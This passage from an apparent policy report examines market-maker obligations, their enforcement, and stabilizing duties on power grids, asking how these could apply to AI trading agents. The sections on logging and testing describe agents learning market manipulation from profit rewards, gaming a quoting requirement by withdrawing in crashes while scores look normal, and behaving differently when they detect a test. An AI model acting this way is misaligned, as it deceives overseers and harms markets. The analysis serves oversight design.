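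The duty and the rebate change at the same threshold, so a comparison across it can't separate their effects. Bessembinder and colleagues also could not tell how often the quoting minimum changed what a DMM did. Clark-Joseph and colleagues call DMMs' formal obligations "mild". Some of what DMMs add may come from their privileges, which make it worthwhile to be present in a stock all day.

Zhang, of Stockholm University, found that a scheme to pay market makers in Stockholm's 30 largest stocks lowered their cost of processing orders, so they charged investors less. Zhang describes the result as a transfer of welfare from the exchange to investors. It suggests that payment can narrow spreads even in heavily traded stocks, where a duty to quote would seldom change what market makers do.

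### Days when voluntary firms stay away

Anand and Venkataraman (2012), in *Should Exchanges impose Market Maker obligations?*, studied the days when a market maker would rather not trade, which monthly averages mostly obscure. They used Toronto Stock Exchange records that identify the accounts behind every trade. Their sample covers 1,286 stocks on 245 days in 2006.

The Toronto Stock Exchange assigned one designated market maker (DMM) to each stock. The DMM had to quote prices to both buy and sell, stay within a maximum spread, moderate price swings, and fill orders up to a guaranteed size. In return, it paid lower fees and could take 40% of incoming orders, up to that size, ahead of investors whose orders had been waiting longer. It had no private view of the order book. The data did not label voluntary market makers, so Anand and Venkataraman searched for accounts that traded like DMMs,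 for example by reversing their positions often and holding little overnight, and found 152.

At least one of these accounts traded on 79% of days in the largest fifth of companies and on 12% of days in the smallest fifth. Designated market makers traded on 78% of days in the smallest fifth.

Voluntary firms were active more often when a stock was at its most volatile (42% of cases) than when it was at its calmest (31%). They stayed away when trading was thin or one-sided, which makes it hard to resell what they buy. In small companies' stocks, their participation fell from 22% on the busiest days to 4% on the quietest. Designated market makers (DMMs) still traded on more than 70% of the quietest days and took part in one trade in four. Some of the decline in voluntary firms' participation occurred because participation means making at least one trade, and there are fewer trades to make on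 a quiet day. But the same was true for DMMs, whose participation fell much less.

DMMs earned an average of about C$245 per stock per day when voluntary firms were present and C$89 when they were absent. DMMs should have earned more without competition if the voluntary firms had stayed away at random, so the lower profit suggests that those firms were avoiding unattractive days. On the days they stayed away, DMMs also built up positions during the day that were five to ten times as large, and tended to buy falling stocks and sell rising ones. DMMs still made money on average, before staff and capital costs, so in ordinary conditions the duty reduced their profit without eliminating it.

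Toronto's DMMs also traded, without any obligation, in stocks that the exchange had not assigned to them. Anand and Venkataraman repeated their analysis using this trading as the voluntary group and reached similar conclusions. The same traders apparently behaved differently in their assigned stocks, which makes the duty a more likely explanation than the character of the firms, although an assignment also brought privileges.

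The later version of the study, Anand and Venkataraman's *Market Conditions, Fragility and the Economics of Market Making* (2015), found that market makers "scale back in unison" when conditions are unfavourable, both within a stock and across many stocks. This happened in large stocks too, and the DMM made up for some of the lost liquidity. The data can't show how voluntary firms would have behaved without a DMM. Some might have stayed, knowing that nobody else would trade with investors.

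### Companies that hire a market maker

Several European exchanges allow a listed company to hire a market maker for its own shares, under a contract that specifies the market maker's obligation and often its payment. The table compares three studies: *The Value of the Designated Market Maker* (Venkataraman and Waisburd, 2006) on Paris, *How Do Designated Market Makers Create Value for Small-Caps?* (Menkveld and Wang, 2008) on Amsterdam, and *Paying for Market Quality* (Anand, Tanggaard and Weaver, 2007) on Stockholm. The last column gives the abnormal return, which is the part of the change in share price that overall market movement does not explain.

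| Market and period | Companies with a contract | Comparison group | Change in liquidity | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1992–1998 | 75 | 206 companies trading only in auctions | More frequent trading, smaller order imbalances | Nearly 5% |
| Amsterdam, 2000–2002 | 74 | 27 eligible companies without a contract | Effective spread down from 1.37% to 1.10% | 3.5% |
| Stockholm, 2002–2004 | 50 | Similar stocks without a contract | Quoted spread down by more than half | Roughly 5% |

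The less active stocks in Paris traded only in two auctions a day, so the Paris result is not a change in spread. If an auction attracted too few orders on one side, no trade took place. According to an earlier draft, *The Value of the Designated Market Maker* (2005), the designated dealer helped by reducing these temporary imbalances.

Stockholm provides the cleanest test of a duty that companies pay for in cash, because its market makers had no private information about orders and no special trading rights from the exchange. Companies negotiated the maximum spread and the fee, which averaged only about $3,000 a month. MSC Konsult's spread averaged more than 16% before its contract set a maximum of 4%. Another company agreed to the same maximum although its spread already averaged 2.5%, so it was paying for protection on days when the spread would otherwise be unusually wide. Anand and colleagues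 found that when the spread was wider than the contract allowed, the market makers were more likely to trade by waiting for others to accept their quotes. They were also more likely to trade against market movements than before they signed. The 2009 published version of the study identifies low trading activity, wide spreads and unequal information among investors as conditions that favour such a contract.

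The Amsterdam comparison is harder to interpret. Menkveld and Wang report that effective spreads in the contract stocks fell by 1.94 percentage points relative to the 27 stocks without contracts. But spreads in the contract stocks fell by only 0.27 points, and most of the difference comes from spreads widening by about 1.7 points in the other stocks. When the contracts began in October 2001, Euronext abolished the *hoekman*, a market maker who had to quote continuously and keep a fair and orderly market. It moved the least traded stocks into auctions unless they hired a replacement. The study may therefore measure the harm of losing a market maker as much as the benefit of hiring one. Euronext also waived order fees for the new market makers, which could explain some of the narrowing in spreads.

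The share price gains look large next to the cost of the service. The average Amsterdam company was worth €490 million, so a 3.5% gain comes to about €17 million. At least one bank, ABN-AMRO, offered the service free to its corporate finance clients, hoping to sell them other products. Either investors value guaranteed liquidity very highly, or the announcement contained other good news. Menkveld and Wang doubt that hiring a market maker was merely a signal of a company's quality. If it were, investors would have marked down the companies that did not hire one, but Menkveld and Wang found no such fall.

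Companies that expect the greatest benefit are the most likely to sign up, so these studies probably overstate what a typical company would gain. The NYSE threshold avoids that bias, since every NYSE stock has a DMM, and it gives a much smaller effect, a reduction of about 9% in the quoted spread. The two kinds of result are not directly comparable, because the threshold only tightens an existing duty in stocks that were already far easier to trade.

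More recent studies examine whether a stock benefits from having more designated market makers (DMMs). Theissen and Westheide's *One for the Money, Two for the Show?* (2022) found that liquidity on Xetra, Deutsche Börse's electronic market, improved when the number of DMMs rose and worsened when it fell. *Market Liquidity and Competition Among Designated Market Makers* (2025) found that spreads narrowed after contract terms changed in Paris, and that liquidity improved most where competition among DMMs increased most. The obligation may therefore improve liquidity less with a single obliged firm per stock, the traditional NYSE arrangement, than with several competing firms.

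### How much of this applies to crashes

The evidence for thinly traded stocks in ordinary times is consistent across countries and methods, but there is less evidence on crashes. The Toronto sample, from 2006, leaves out days on which a stock moved by about 12% or more, and that year had nothing like the flash crash of 2010. Anand and Venkataraman write that it isn't economically viable for DMMs to stabilize highly stressed markets, and that most exchanges rely on trading halts instead. The Stockholm study covers 20 trading days before and after each contract began. The NYSE threshold study includes May 2010, but only as one month in more than four years of averages.

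The Amsterdam evidence comes closest to testing market makers under stress. After the contracts began, effective spreads in the contract stocks moved less closely with spreads in the wider market, compared with stocks that had no contract. The fee waiver can't easily explain that result. Menkveld and Wang also found that market makers took part in 29% of trades on the tenth of days when a stock's spread was widest, and 17% on the tenth when it was narrowest. The published version, *How do Designated Market Makers Create Value for Small-Cap Stocks?* (2013), found that the market makers lost money on the wide-spread days. In 2002, a trader at one of the firms had told a Dutch newspaper that "you lose money for sure when the market is very volatile."

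These firms kept trading at a loss on bad days, which is what an affirmative obligation is meant to achieve. But the standard Amsterdam contract required only a spread of at most 4% and quotes for at least €10,000 of stock. Like the US quoting bands, it let market makers lower their quotes as the price fell. The contract studies therefore measure the value of having somebody to trade with, but do not show whether an obligation can slow a fall.

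There is little evidence from an actual crisis, and it comes from Nasdaq, which competes with the NYSE for listings. In Markets Media's *Are designated market makers really better in stressed markets*, Nasdaq's chief economist compared opening auctions in March 2020, when prices fell sharply because of COVID-19. In the five minutes after the opening, prices moved less in Nasdaq-listed stocks, which open without a DMM, than in NYSE-listed ones. The two exchanges list different kinds of companies, so the comparison is less well controlled than the evidence from the 2015 outages. The result is still evidence against the assumption that a DMM's judgement makes opening prices steadier under stress.

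## Detecting and punishing breaches

An obligation changes what a market maker does only if breaking it costs more than keeping it. Exchanges and regulators have caught many market makers trading when they should have stood aside, but far fewer failing to trade when required, because a missing bid leaves much less evidence than an improper trade.

### The specialist trading cases

The largest cases concerned the negative obligation. Between 1999 and 2003, specialists at all seven firms that handled NYSE stocks traded with customers whose orders they should have matched with each other. Suppose one customer wants to sell 1,000 shares immediately and another wants to buy 1,000. In a practice called interpositioning, a specialist buys from the seller at $50.00 and sells to the buyer at $50.05, making $50 that belonged to the customers. In the related practice of trading ahead, he might buy the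 seller's shares and keep them, leaving the other customer to buy later from somebody else at a worse price.

Five firms settled in March 2004 for $241.8 million without admitting or denying the charges (SEC 2004). The other two agreed that July to pay $5.2 million (SEC 2004). About $158 million of the combined $247 million was repayment, and the rest was penalties.

Regulators could prove these breaches because the exchange's computers had recorded both customers' orders and the specialist's trades. The NYSE had the same records all along. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005) explains why the exchange missed most of the violations until late 2002.

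The exchange's surveillance program raised an alert only if the customer's order had been visible for at least 90 seconds, later reduced to 60. It also ignored cases in which the specialist's spread was narrower than 6.25 cents, the smallest price step when stocks traded in sixteenths. The NYSE kept that threshold for almost a year and a half after it switched to cents, so specialists could take a few cents at a time without setting off an alert. For each firm, analysts generally reviewed alerts from one randomly chosen day a month, and usually no more than three of them.

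Even so, the program produced nearly 4,000 alerts from 1999 to 2002. Analysts believed that about three-quarters of the alerts they reviewed were likely violations, but they referred only about 200 for investigation. Investigators asked the firms for explanations and accepted their claims that the trades were accidental, even though matching two customers took two keystrokes and trading ahead of them took several more. They dropped one case because the customer had lost only $37.

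Over those four years the NYSE issued six warning letters and 24 fines for these practices. The fines totaled about $17,500, or roughly one dollar for every $9,000 that customers lost between 1999 and 2003. The NYSE fined one firm in 1996 for 28 instances of trading ahead, cautioned it in 1998 for 24 more, and fined it $1,000 in 1999 for another 30. The SEC compared such penalties to "traffic tickets". It censured the NYSE but did not seek a civil penalty, partly because the exchange agreed to set aside $20 million for outside audits of its oversight.

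The NYSE also changed its software. Investment Executive, a trade publication, reported that by April 2005 specialists could not trade ahead of a customer's electronic order without entering an explanation for the exchange to review.

### Why the criminal cases failed

Federal prosecutors charged 15 specialists with securities fraud in 2005. The evidence against one of them, David Finnerty, who had handled General Electric's stock, was unusually detailed. Exchange records showed 26,283 interpositioning trades, which earned his firm $4.5 million, or about $171 each. Former clerks testified that he had told them to make such trades. His defence pointed out that the interpositioning trades were less than 1% of all his trades.

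A jury convicted Finnerty, but the trial judge set the verdict aside, and an appeals court upheld that decision in July 2008. In *United States v. Finnerty*, Chief Judge Jacobs (2008) wrote that fraud requires some act that gives the victim a false impression. Prosecutors had shown that Finnerty profited from breaking an NYSE rule, but not that he had communicated anything false to his customers.

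Later that month, the Second Circuit also reversed the convictions of two other specialists in *United States v. Hayward* (2008). By then, prosecutors had dropped seven cases and lost two at trial, according to 6abc's *Court Overturns Convictions of NYSE Specialists* (2008). Henson's *Judge Vacates Convictions Of NYSE Floor Traders* (2008) reported that a judge vacated two more convictions in August. Prosecutors dropped the remaining case, so none of the 15 prosecutions produced a lasting conviction.

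Complete trading records showed what had happened, but they did not guarantee punishment because the fraud law required more. Records may also not show who was responsible. In a separate SEC case against individual specialists, those who had not settled argued that nobody had proved their part in the trades.

### Punishing a failure to act

An exchange that faults a specialist for buying too little has to establish what the market needed and what he could reasonably have done. SEC chairman Ruder told Congress in 1988 that few regulatory questions were harder than how to judge market makers under extreme stress. He wrote that they could not be expected to "buy the company" when everyone else was selling, but should still try to keep the market liquid.

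The strongest response to a failure to act came after the 1987 crash. By September 1988, the NYSE had taken eleven stocks from seven of its 55 specialist firms and reassigned them to others, according to the SEC (1988). It took J.P. Morgan's stock from one firm three months after the crash and reassigned the last four stocks almost eight months later. One firm gave up the stock of A.G. Edwards, a stockbroker, as well as that of E.F. Hutton, because Hutton was about to be taken over and losing its stock alone would have meant little.

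A specialist who loses a stock loses all future profit from it, so reassignment can be a heavier penalty than a fine. But the exchanges used this penalty only for the worst cases. *Implementation of the Division's and the Commission's Recommendations* (Ketchum, 1988) reports that the American Stock Exchange reviewed trading in every stock and identified 70 in which the specialist's performance may have been inadequate. The exchange had reassigned two by October. Four regional exchanges found nothing that called for discipline.

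Before the crash, the NYSE judged specialists largely through questionnaires that floor brokers filled out each quarter. SEC staff wanted it to compare specialists with one another as well. The NYSE was reluctant, because a specialist could rank near the bottom and still meet the required standard. This objection is reasonable in normal times, but in a crash, the behaviour of others facing the same shock may be the best available evidence of what was practicable.

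A smaller case shows how much work it takes to enforce the standard against one person. On 22 February 2001, specialist Thomas Caterina received an order to sell 86,900 shares of Bay View Capital, about 70% of the stock's average daily volume that month. He matched 12,300 shares with waiting buyers at $5.50. He then lowered his published bid to $4.00, paged one likely buyer, and 53 seconds later bought 74,200 shares for his firm at $4.50. The price soon recovered, and the NYSE estimated the firm's profit at $39,047.

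Caterina had bought when nobody else was buying, but he had let the price fall 18% in a single step. An experienced specialist testified that only a series of sales at gradually lower prices would justify a drop that large. The NYSE decided that Caterina had not tried hard enough to find buyers, and fined him $40,000 and his firm $25,000 for this and three other violations. The SEC upheld the penalties in *In the Matter of the Application of SIG Specialists, Inc* (2005), more than four years after the trade.

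This case was unusually easy to detect because Caterina reported himself the same afternoon and the purchase at $4.50 was on record. If he had refused to buy, the NYSE would have had to work out from other people's trades what his bid should have been. The same firm, SIG Specialists, agreed that month to pay $100,000 in another case for failing to maintain a fair and orderly market, according to Investment Executive.

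Even an exchange can fail to notice that a required action did not take place. On 24 January 2023, the NYSE's systems did not run the opening auction in some stocks. The exchange had no written procedure for checking that its auctions had taken place, and it did not know the full extent of the problem for nearly 90 minutes, according to Markets Media's *SEC Fines NYSE $9m for Opening Auction Glitch*. By then the failure had already affected traders, including through trading pauses in 84 securities.

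### Vague standards and precise numbers

Caterina admitted breaking two precise rules that required him to get an official's approval before letting the price fall by a full dollar or triggering certain customers' sell orders. He contested only the charge that he had failed to provide price continuity. He argued that the rule did not specify what steps he had to take or how hard he had to look for a buyer, and that the exchange was punishing him for ignoring unwritten floor customs. The SEC rejected his appeal, but other market makers can make the same argument whenever an exchange enforces a broad standard.

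Breaches of a quoting requirement are much easier to prove, because a computer can search for periods without a quote. NYSE Arca fined one market maker $100,000 for hundreds of thousands of such gaps, Mondaq reported. Technical failures, volatility during the COVID-19 pandemic and the firm's own risk controls did not excuse them. The rejection of risk controls as an excuse matters for automated trading, where position limits can conflict with a duty to buy.

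Fines for market makers that miss their quoting obligations are small. NYSE American's schedule, published by the SEC, starts at $250 for failing to keep two-sided quotes. The NYSE's maximum fine for a minor violation was $5,000 (Federal Register, February 2012), and a designated market maker's failure to meet its quoting percentage could count as one (Federal Register, April 2012).

In the earlier pension fund example, the market maker lost $1.88 on each share it bought if the price fell to $98. At that rate, a $5,000 fine equals the loss on about 2,650 shares. A firm that expected to buy more than that would save money by leaving and paying the fine. It would still risk formal charges for a serious breach, or the loss of its assigned stocks, but the threat of losing stocks has weakened as the assignments have become less profitable.

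Market makers also have an incentive to meet a precise numerical requirement as cheaply as possible. Before 2010, firms met the duty to quote with stub quotes, which were priced too far from the market to be likely to trade. A program that checked only whether a quote existed would have passed every one. The NYSE's surveillance program had the same weakness. It ignored gains below 6.25 cents, so the safe way to break the rule was to keep each gain below that amount.

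Automatic execution has solved part of the problem, but it can hold a firm only to quotes the firm has already published. In January 2007 the NYSE fined seven specialist firms a total of $2.8 million, partly because they had failed to trade at their own published prices. According to Investment Executive, the exchange said its new system would largely prevent this because a computer would now execute orders against the quotes.

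The approval rules that Caterina broke suggest a compromise. They did not require him to buy at any particular price, but for a large drop he had to bring in an official before the trade. An exchange can use a numerical threshold to determine when to examine a market maker's conduct, and a broader standard to judge whether that conduct was acceptable. This makes it harder to comply in form only, though someone still has to do the examining.

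### Two attempts to widen oversight

Exchanges can discipline only their members and others who have agreed to their rules. Two US regulators tried and failed to bring more automated traders under supervision.

The CFTC, which regulates futures, proposed Regulation AT in 2015. Automated systems were then on at least one side of more than 60% of futures trading, and some firms with large volumes were not registered with the agency. The CFTC (2015) wanted many of these firms to register, install risk controls, test and monitor their algorithms, and keep records for inspection. The industry objected most strongly to a provision that would have given the agency access to firms' source code without a subpoena. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020. That December it adopted three general principles, which require exchanges to prevent and detect disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk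 controls to orders, and report significant disruptions.

The SEC's dealer rule, adopted in February 2024, would have required firms to register as dealers if their regular trading had the effect of providing liquidity, even if they had no customers (Katten, *US Federal Court Vacates SEC's Dealer Rule*). These firms would also have had to join a self-regulatory organization, a private body such as FINRA that supervises its members (Venable, *Federal Judge Finds SEC Dealer Rule Outside Statutory Authority*, 2024).

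A federal judge in Texas struck down the SEC's dealer rule on 21 November 2024. According to Mondaq's *Revisiting the SEC's Attempted Expansion of the Dealer Definition*, he reasoned that Congress used "dealer" to mean someone who does business with or for customers, while private funds and proprietary traders act for themselves. The SEC dropped its appeal on 20 February 2025 (Wink, Culhaci and Behar, 2025, *SEC Withdraws Appeal of Court Decision to Vacate Its Dealer Rules*).

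Both rules would have let regulators see who was supplying liquidity, and Regulation AT would also have given them records of how the algorithms worked, but neither would have obliged anyone to keep buying in a crash. The Texas ruling is the more serious obstacle to a stabilizing obligation for AI agents, because it suggests that the SEC needs new authority from Congress to treat a trader as a dealer based solely on the trader's effect on liquidity.

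### Logging what an AI agent does

An AI agent can leave much better evidence of a failure to act than a specialist could. Its owner can record every order and cancellation, the market data the agent received, its instructions, the capital it had left, and the version of the model that was running. If an agent cancels its bids at 2:45 p.m. and its owner blames a faulty data feed, investigators can use these records to check whether the feed was correct.

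An investigator can also rerun the same version of the model on the same information with one detail changed. If the agent keeps bidding with twice the capital, a shortage of capital probably explains why it left. Nobody could rerun Caterina's 53 seconds with a different amount of money in his account. The agent's own written explanation is weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision.

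Somebody still has to review even good records, and this can easily be neglected, as thousands of alerts were at the NYSE. Retail agents would be especially hard to monitor because different companies may hold the model, the instructions and the trading records.

### Testing how it reacts

An exchange could also test an agent before allowing it to make markets, much as grid operators test types of equipment before connecting them. Financial officials have suggested stress tests for trading agents. A simple test would replay data from the 2010 crash and check whether the agent kept bidding.

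Many AI agents can respond differently to the same conditions, so one successful run proves little. An agent that withdraws in 3% of runs still has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 100 runs without withdrawing. To detect rarer failures, an exchange would need many more runs, and the results would apply only to crashes similar to those it tested.

Recorded prices also do not respond to the agent's orders. If it buys 10,000 shares in a replay, the price still follows its historical path, so the test cannot show whether the purchase would have slowed the fall. Measuring that effect requires a simulated market in which other traders react. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) describes experiments of this kind that Rauterberg and his colleagues ran to study manipulation.

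The researchers rewarded their trading agents only for profit. The agents held a contract whose value depended on the average price in the simulated market. Without being told to manipulate the market, agents trained by two different methods learned to trade heavily at a loss, because moving the average price raised the contract's value by more than they lost on the trades. The other traders gained overall, so they would have had no reason to complain.

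An agent could learn to evade an obligation in the same way. If its reward combined trading profit with a bonus for quoting 15% of the time, it might learn to quote in quiet minutes and stop quoting in dangerous ones. This could happen without the developer intending it, and the agent's monthly score would look normal.

A familiar crash also makes a poor test because a language model that has read about 6 May 2010 may recognize the prices and know that the market recovered within minutes. It can then buy with a confidence that traders lacked that afternoon. Testers can change the names, dates and prices, but an agent may still notice signs that the money is not real and behave differently when it is. Comparing live behaviour with test results would help to catch this, but the most important comparison is during a crash, and an exchange might wait years for one.

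An exchange cannot assume that a model's test results still hold after an update, because the new version may trade better on ordinary days but withdraw sooner in a crash. Changes to the agent's instructions can have the same effect. A professional firm could keep running the approved version until its replacement had passed, but a retail customer who uses an outside company's agent may not know that the model has changed. Investigators would also need access to retired versions, since they cannot replay a decision on a model that its developer has deleted.

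### Who would be liable

Rauterberg points out that the law against market manipulation generally requires proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an agent that learned a manipulative strategy on its own. The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in December 2023, would have removed that requirement. Anyone who deployed an AI system would have been liable for its violations of securities law unless they had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent them. Congress did not pass the bill before the session ended in January 2025.

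Proving intent is less of an obstacle when the obligation is affirmative. To enforce a quoting requirement, an exchange only has to show that the quotes were missing. Even the NYSE's broad rule on fair and orderly markets did not require proof of intent, according to the SEC's 2005 order.

Exchanges already hold firms responsible when their software fails to act. One designated market maker relied on its algorithm to quote at an opening instead of entering quotes by hand, and a delay kept the quotes from appearing in time. WealthBriefing (2020) reported that the firm paid $50,000 to settle that and related charges. Another firm went fully electronic in May 2020 without adapting strategies that depended on trading-floor staff. When one strategy failed to start, nobody could step in to supply liquidity as trading resumed after a halt. According to *Broker-Dealer Settles NYSE and NYSE Arca Charges*,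 the firm paid $55,000 for this and for gaps in its quotes.

These cases suggest that when a professional firm uses an AI agent to make markets, the firm, as deployer, should be liable. The firm has accepted the obligation, receives any payment for it, and decides how much capital the agent can use. The developer usually has no agreement with the exchange, though it may be the only party that can explain why an update changed the agent's behaviour. A firm could ask for a contract that makes the developer pay for losses caused by an undisclosed change, but a small firm may not have the bargaining power to get one.

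The account holder is a poor choice to hold liable when the agent belongs to a retail customer. Brokers' terms place risk on customers, but not a duty to support the market, and few customers could test a model. A "reasonable steps" defence would also excuse most of them, since they can do little more than choose a well-known agent and give it clear instructions. If only customers could be held liable, a fault in the model could leave nobody liable.

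## Power grids, where machines already carry stabilizing obligations

Power stations carried stabilizing obligations long before anyone traded by computer. Most large ones respond to a disturbance within seconds, without human approval. But in some failures, many machines followed their settings correctly and made the disturbance worse.

### Frequency and the droop rule

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators have to produce power at the rate that customers use it. The current completes 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz), in North America and 50 in Europe. The large generators in power stations spin in step with that frequency. When a power station fails, demand exceeds supply, and for the first few moments the missing energy comes from the momentum of the machines still spinning. They slow down, so the frequency falls. When a large customer disconnects, the machines speed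 up and the frequency rises. Any generator can therefore detect an imbalance by measuring the frequency at its own terminals. If nothing corrects a large deviation, protective equipment starts to disconnect generators and customers, which can lead to a blackout.

Generators correct deviations through a rule called droop control. Each one raises its output in proportion to the fall in frequency, and lowers it in proportion to a rise:

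extra output = capacity × (fall in frequency − deadband) ÷ (droop × target frequency)

The deadband is a small frequency deviation that the generator may ignore. The droop is the percentage change in frequency that would move the generator from zero to full output, so a smaller droop means a stronger response. US rules set a maximum droop of 5% and a maximum deadband of 0.036 Hz, according to the law firm Bracewell's summary, *FERC Orders Primary Frequency Response Without Compensation*.

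Suppose a 500 MW gas plant is producing 400 MW when a power station elsewhere fails and the frequency drops from 60 to 59.90 Hz. The fall beyond the deadband is 0.064 Hz, and 5% of 60 Hz is 3 Hz, so the plant adds 500 × 0.064 ÷ 3, or about 10.7 MW. A hundred such plants would add about 1,070 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, without communicating with each other. Droop stops the fall but leaves the frequency slightly low. The grid operator then restores it to 60 Hz over the following minutes by ordering some plants to produce more.

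### An unpaid duty and a paid service

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) made primary frequency response a condition of connecting to the grid. Its Order 842, *Essential Reliability Services and the Evolving Bulk-Power System* (2018), requires new generators of all sizes and types to install, maintain and operate equipment that can provide it. The droop and deadband limits had previously been voluntary guidelines from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids. Inside Energy & Environment's *FERC Requires Generators to Provide Primary Frequency Response* (2018) reports that FERC acted partly because frequency response was declining. The order provides no payment for new generators, and FERC later clarified that it didn't entitle existing ones to payment either, according to RTO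 Insider's *No Pay Required for Frequency Response, FERC Reiterates*.

The order imposes its duty without payment, but it does not require a plant to hold back spare capacity, which would be more expensive. A solar farm that is selling all the power it can produce can reduce output when the frequency is high, but cannot increase it when the frequency is low. Keeping 10 MW in reserve all year would mean giving up the income from selling that power. Regulators created a market for this more expensive service. FERC's *Order No. 819* (2015) allows generators to sell frequency response at market rates, and a standard that took effect in 2016 requires the organizations that balance each area's supply and demand to meet a minimum level of response.

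### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

In 2005 and 2006, Germany introduced rules that required generators on the low-voltage network, including rooftop solar panels, to switch off immediately if the frequency rose to 50.2 Hz, according to Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys. A high frequency means that the grid has too much power, so switching off would help lower it. At the time, solar also produced so little that losing all of it would hardly have mattered.

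Within a few years, the solar capacity with this setting had grown to the equivalent of about 9 to 13 large power plants, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economy ministry (BMWi). The balancing reserve for the connected European grid could cover only 3 GW. If a 1 GW surplus had pushed the frequency to 50.2 Hz on a sunny day and 10 GW of solar had switched off at once, the grid would have been short by 9 GW, three times the reserve. The rule was meant to protect the grid, but it had become pro-cyclical because so many machines shared one threshold.

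Inverters convert a solar panel's direct current into alternating current. Testing them individually could not reveal this danger, because an inverter that switched off at 50.2 Hz was working correctly. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, an account by the testing and certification company DNV, recommends testing the whole system as well as its components.

A government ordinance of July 2012 allowed three years for changing the settings. Systems of 10 kW or less were exempt. Grid operators had to do and finance the work, and owners had to cooperate. *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), by FNN, a German technical body for grid operation, had estimated the cost for the solar systems at €65 million to €175 million, excluding some management costs. Each upgrade could involve a grid operator, an owner, an installer and a manufacturer, which caused delays. By August 2014, 200,000 systems had been retrofitted,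 according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014).

The retrofitted inverters switch off at different frequencies, so they no longer all disconnect at once. Newer inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. With a 5% droop that starts at 50.2 Hz, for example, a rise to 50.45 Hz cuts output by 10%. EU grid codes now require this gradual response from new solar inverters, and manufacturers have to certify it. *Fact check no increased blackout risk when sun out*, an article in the solar trade publication pv Europe, reports that this response has already helped to stabilize the frequency in real disturbances.

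### Solar farms that disconnected too early

The 2003 version of IEEE 1547, an American engineering standard for equipment on local distribution networks, also required small generators to disconnect quickly when voltage or frequency was abnormal, partly to avoid keeping a damaged line live while crews repaired it. The 2018 version requires them to "ride through" most disturbances, which means staying connected within specified limits. If the frequency drops to between 57.0 and 58.8 Hz, for example, they must stay connected for at least 299 seconds. They must also follow a droop rule when the frequency is too high. The standard is binding only where a state or utility adopts it.

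Large solar farms had similar trouble. On 16 August 2016 a wildfire in southern California caused a series of short circuits on transmission lines, and after one of them about 1,200 MW of solar power stopped. The grid's frequency never fell below about 59.87 Hz, but many inverters calculated it from a briefly distorted voltage signal, got a result below 57 Hz, and shut down. In Texas, faults near Odessa cut solar output by about 1,100 MW in May 2021 and 1,700 MW in June 2022, when conventional plants also lost more than 800 MW.

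PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, approved voluntary guidelines with its stakeholders in 2019. FERC did not approve a mandatory ride-through standard for large solar, wind and battery plants until July 2025, almost nine years after the California event, according to Mondaq's *NERC proposes which reliability standards will initially be applicable to non-BES IBRs*.

### Data centers that switched to backup power

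A data center that disconnects leaves too much power on the grid, so frequency and voltage rise. NERC's *Incident Review* describes such a case in Virginia on 10 July 2024. A lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line, and automatic switches at each end repeatedly tried to restore the connection, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. The grid's protection worked properly and ended each one in less than a tenth of a second.

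About 1,500 MW of demand nevertheless disappeared, all of it from data centers whose own controls had switched them to backup power. Some of those controls count voltage dips. They typically move the center to backup power after three dips in a minute, and it stays there until staff reconnect it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, which was harmless, but operators had to lower the voltage.

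The setting is prudent for a data center's owner, who has backup generators and sensitive equipment, because a series of dips may be the first sign of an outage. A market maker that cancels its bids in a crash makes the same kind of choice, since leaving protects the firm and shifts the problem to everyone else.

In a larger event on 22 July 2026, another 230-kilovolt line failed in Northern Virginia, and data centers using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused centers using a further 1,099 MW to switch too, according to preliminary findings that PJM and the utility Dominion presented. PJM's total demand fell by almost 4%, or about 3,800 MW (slightly less than the two groups combined). Operators cut generation and restored the balance within nine minutes. Utility Dive reported that ERCOT, the grid operator in Texas, has counted 28 events since the start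 of 2023 in which at least 100 MW of computing demand disconnected.

### The Iberian blackout

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was mainly a failure to control voltage. Frequency is nearly the same throughout a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place and depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power.

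That day the voltage in Spain rose too high and generators disconnected to avoid damage, which raised the voltage further. The cascade took about 90 seconds. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW, all the demand on both national grids. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report on the Iberian blackout in March 2026. The report lists many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, generator disconnections, and "uneven stabilisation capabilities" (ENTSO-E, 2026). ENTSO-E's president said the problem was voltage control, not renewable energy, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. The panel did find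 that some rooftop solar systems had disconnected because of their inverters' protection settings. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, denied wrongdoing.

Spain's rules contributed to the weakness. Many of its wind and solar plants had to keep a fixed ratio between reactive and ordinary power, so they did not absorb more reactive power as the voltage rose. The plants complied, but the obligation wasn't a stabilizing one, because the required action did not depend on the disturbance.

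### The new rules for data centers

Texas was the first large US grid to require data centers to stay connected during disturbances. ERCOT's *Large Computational Load Ride-Through Requirements* (2026) took effect on 1 August 2026. The table shows how long a center must stay connected at each voltage, measured where it connects to the grid.

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
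|---|---|
| Above 120% | May disconnect |
| 110% to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Indefinitely |
| 80% to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

A data center may use less power during a deep voltage dip, but it must generally return to at least 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering to 90%. It must also stay connected indefinitely at frequencies between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for 299 seconds at frequencies somewhat outside that range.

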